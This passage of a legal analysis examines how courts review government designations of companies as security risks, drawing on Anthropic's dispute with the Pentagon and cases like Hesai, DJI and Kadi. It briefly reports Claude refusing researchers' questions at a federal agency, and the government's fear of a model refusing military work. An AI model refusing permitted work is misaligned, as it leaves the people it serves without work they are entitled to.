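In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". The government's whole analysis was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, they warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government no longer claimed otherwise in court. Its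 remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. The court concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. It also noted that, days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a statute that would have treated the company as essential to national security.

The D.C. Circuit saw the risk differently. It accepted that Anthropic might mean well, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model that refused to do its job. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The refusal seems to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court had also considered.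 That court noted that the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

The designation hurt Anthropic's business before the first injunction. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring, but the California court gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company.

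For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. Other federal agencies are free to use it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

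### How long relief took

| Party | From naming to first relief | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first statute) | 4 weeks | An injunction, then a final ruling in its favour |
| Xiaomi | 8 weeks | An injunction, then removal |
| WuXi AppTec | 2 months | An injunction |
| Two Italian businesses | 10 weeks | Removal without a lawsuit |
| Luokung | 16 weeks | An injunction, then removal |
| Banca Privada d'Andorra | 11 months | Withdrawal, after the bank had collapsed |
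| FBME | 13 months | A temporary block on a ban that the court later upheld |
| Hesai | 30 months | A right to reply, but not removal |
| DJI | 46 months | Partial reconsideration, but not removal |
| Mexican institutions | None | Postponements |

The courts caused only about half of DJI's delay, because the company waited two years before it sued. Large companies with urgent claims got help within weeks, but even four weeks would have been too slow for Banca Privada d'Andorra, which lost its independence in a day. A start-up that runs its whole product on one cloud account is more like the bank than Xiaomi, because it could lose all its customers before its lawyers finished drafting a complaint.

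### What American courts require

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive a person of liberty or property without due process of law, and companies count as persons. A company must first show that it has lost something the amendment protects. Under the courts' "stigma-plus" test, damage to its reputation counts only if the company also lost a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts, or if the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its line of business.

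Hesai and DJI appealed to the same court over the same list, and this test explains why only Hesai won on due process. Hesai argued that the listing automatically barred it from some government contracts and grants, and the court agreed. DJI forfeited that argument by not making it. It argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its business, which was hard to show because DJI said it was still the market leader.

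A company that passes the test is normally entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to reply, at least in writing, before the decision becomes final. The D.C. Circuit developed these requirements in cases about alleged terrorist organisations. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), it applied them to a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama had ordered Ralls to sell the projects but had not shown it any of the evidence. The court did not give the projects back, and the two sides settled the following year.

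In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2011), another appeal court reviewed the Treasury's decision to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity. The Treasury had taken years to tell the charity most of its reasons. The court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. But the court left the designation in place because it thought a fair procedure would not have changed the result.

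The Pentagon made the same argument against Hesai and lost. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, reasoned that nobody could know what Hesai would have said about evidence it had never seen. He also cited an earlier case where the court granted relief even though it had no reason to think the accused could have changed the Secretary's mind. In Washington, at least, an agency that skips the procedure altogether will have trouble defending itself by arguing that its accusation was true.

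A company can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. Little evidence is required. A court will uphold a finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if the judges would have decided otherwise. The government's evidence against Xiaomi did not meet that standard, but the news article about DJI's subsidies did.

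Export control is a large exception. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most APA review, so a company on the Entity List can generally argue only that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The same limits apply to a customer who loses its supplier because of an "is informed" letter, which is the fastest binding notice available against a cloud customer and one of the hardest to challenge. A listed company can ask the interagency committee to remove it, but the committee needs a unanimous vote to remove a name and only a majority to add one.

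### Why an advisory may escape review

Two Supreme Court cases show the difference that a legal prohibition makes. A Wisconsin police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell alcohol to Norma Constantineau. The Court held in 1971 that she should have had notice and a hearing. In Louisville, police sent about 800 merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters", including Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that he had no due process claim because the flyer had hurt his reputation without changing his legal rights.

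The September advisory resembles the Louisville flyer because it doesn't forbid anyone from serving the six companies. A special measure or a licence requirement would be more like the notice about Constantineau.

The APA probably wouldn't help the six companies either. It generally lets courts review only "final agency action", and under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An advisory meets the first condition but usually not the second. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the D.C. Circuit refused to review an accident report that blamed a pilot who had died in the crash. Her father had evidence that he thought pointed to another cause, but the report did not determine anyone's legal rights.

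An agency can't avoid review just by choosing an informal format. Hegseth announced his ban on business with Anthropic in a social media post, and the government later argued that the post had no legal effect because he lacked the power to impose the ban. The Northern District of California rejected that argument because the order applied immediately and the Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed. An ordinary CISA alert would not count as final action, but a BIS letter that "recommends" dropping a customer might if the provider needed a BIS licence and the letter implied that the licensing decision depended on how the provider responded.

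A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States can't claim due process there. Having an American subsidiary or office is usually enough to claim it, and a small bank account has helped. No court seems to have decided whether a prepaid balance with an American cloud provider would be enough. A foreign company can still challenge a binding notice under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), as FBME and Xiaomi did. A laboratory in Hangzhou with no American assets could use neither due process nor the APA to challenge a nonbinding advisory.

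A company that the notice doesn't name but that loses an account through a false match would also have to show that the government, and not just the provider, caused the loss.

Anyone affected by an advisory can ask the agency to correct it under the Information Quality Act of 2000, which requires agencies to have a procedure for such requests. The courts have generally refused to enforce the Act, so the agency's decision is usually final. Filing a request would still be an easy way to point out an impossible release date.

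### The Kadi judgments

In Europe, the leading case took almost 12 years. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, as the UN required, and nobody told him why. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU had to respect his rights of defence even when carrying out a UN decision. It annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months to give the EU time to fix the procedure.

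The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. In its second judgment, in July 2013, the Court set a stricter test than American courts use. The authorities must prove at least one of their reasons, and that reason must be enough on its own to justify the listing. If they want to keep evidence secret from the accused, they can show it to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified. The judges ignore any evidence they aren't shown. The Court found that none of the reasons given for listing Kadi justified it. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

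An American court would ask whether a reasonable official could have believed the accusation, while the European court asks whether the evidence supports it. Under the European test, the Pentagon might well have lost on DJI's subsidies too, because it had an article about what such centres receive but no record of a payment.

The EU also lets the authorities freeze assets before they give reasons, because a warning would defeat the purpose. They must send the reasons with the freeze or soon afterwards. Before deciding to keep someone on the list, however, they must disclose their new evidence and hear the person.

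The *Kadi* rules might not help a company that an EU agency merely criticised, because EU courts can annul only acts with legal effects. The courts can still award damages for other conduct. In 2008, the General Court awarded €56,000 to two officials of the EU's statistical office after anti-fraud investigators let them appear guilty in the press.

### The government's case for speed and secrecy

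Governments give three reasons for limiting these rights. A suspect who gets advance notice can move its assets or hide its ownership. Disclosure can expose a source. And judges know less than officials do about threats to national security.

The concern that advance notice would give a suspect time to move is realistic. Huione's payment business was moving to a new company name within months of FinCEN's finding, and someone running stolen weights could copy them to another provider within hours. American law allows the government to act without advance notice when there is such a risk. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld Puerto Rico's seizure of a yacht without warning to its owner, because the owner could have sailed it away. In *Al Haramain*, the court likewise accepted that the government could freeze the charity's accounts before telling it, because the money might otherwise have disappeared.

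But the agency has to show that the danger is real in the particular case. The Pentagon told the court that companies with advance notice might sell off assets or conceal their owners. Garcia replied that Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list, so it was hard to see what a second warning would change. The same reasoning applies to four of the six companies in the September advisory, because Anthropic had already publicly accused those four. Giving them a week to comment on a draft would not have alerted them to the suspicion, and might have caught some of the errors in the dates.

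The need to protect sources is a better reason to withhold particular facts than to withhold all of them. The argument is weak in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon later filed its entire record on the California court's public docket. According to Anthropic's brief in the D.C. Circuit, the company learned of the second designation on 4 March but didn't receive the determination itself until 19 March. The determination seems to have contained nothing that needed to stay secret for those two weeks.

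Judges defer to officials on security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation after weighing the harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An American court would probably also defer on an urgent order to cut off a hacker's servers. It has less reason to defer to an agency on which of two similarly named companies an account belongs to, because that is an ordinary question of fact that the customer's records may answer.

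The results also partly support the government. The courts eventually upheld the actions against FBME and Al Haramain, and the Pentagon has kept relisting Hesai. If most accused parties are guilty, every extra week of procedure mainly benefits the guilty. But nobody knows what proportion are guilty, because most of the accused never sue and several cases in this section ended before anyone examined the evidence.

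### What each remedy would have changed

| Remedy | Where it could have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge before the notice goes out | The Italian businesses, Xiaomi, WuXi | Anthropic, because its critics had already announced the result |
| Published summary of the evidence | FBME, Hesai, the Mexican institutions | DJI, on the point where the evidence was secret |
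| Automatic expiry | A company whose military links had ended | Banca Privada d'Andorra, which collapsed in days |
| Fast review with cleared counsel | DJI, the Mexican institutions | Xiaomi, since the open evidence was weak enough |
| Correction sent to every recipient | The Italian businesses, Xiaomi | FBME and Banca Privada d'Andorra, which had closed |
| Compensation | The Andorran bank's shareholders, if FinCEN was wrong | FBME, since the court upheld the ban |

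In an internal challenge, an official who had not worked on the case would argue for the accused before the government published the accusation. This would take perhaps a day, and looking up two Italian companies in a business register would have taken less. An engineer could also have told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no way to switch off an installed model. But a junior official can't do much when the head of the department wants a particular answer.

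Since late 2024, the Pentagon has had to publish a summary of its reasons for putting each company on its list. WuXi won its challenge in two months under the new rule, while Hesai and DJI had to begin theirs without published reasons. This suggests that a summary may help companies challenge a listing, but Xiaomi won just as quickly under the old rule. A summary helps most if the company sees it before publication, because customers and banks react to the accusation and may never read the company's reply.

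**Automatic expiry.** Expiry is useful only if officials have to look at the evidence again. The Pentagon already publishes its list every year, and this has not helped Hesai or DJI much. In June 2026, while both companies' appeals were pending, the department relisted them and gave new reasons, so winning an appeal against the old listing would not settle the new one. Expiry would do more for notices about internet addresses, which go out of date by themselves.

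Britain has used **cleared counsel** since 1997. A "special advocate" with a security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused, but generally can't discuss the case with them after seeing it. This makes it hard to rebut a claim that only the accused could explain, such as why two companies share a director. For a cloud customer, a review within 72 hours, while the account was suspended, would probably do more good than a perfect hearing a year later.

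An agency that names the wrong party should send a correction to every provider it notified. This takes little effort, and agencies have little reason to oppose it. When the Treasury removed the Italian businesses from its sanctions list, banks learned of the change through that same list. There is no such list for private notices to cloud providers, so an innocent customer depends on the agency remembering which providers it wrote to. The correction should ask each provider to restore the customer's account, because a provider may not think to reopen an account it has closed.

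**Compensation.** In the United States, an innocent company would usually get nothing. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, excludes claims for defamation, misrepresentation and interference with contracts. A company with fewer than about 500 employees and a modest net worth can sometimes recover legal fees if it wins. In Europe, Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, won €50,000 after the EU sanctioned it without evidence, though it had claimed millions in lost business.

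By 2016, only compensation could have helped the Andorran bank's owners. But compensation might make officials slower to admit mistakes, because withdrawing a notice would then cost money. Governments could reduce that risk by paying a small fixed amount whenever an agency withdraws a notice that named an innocent customer, whether or not anyone was careless. A start-up that lost its servers for a week might benefit more from a modest sum paid promptly than from the right to sue for its full loss.
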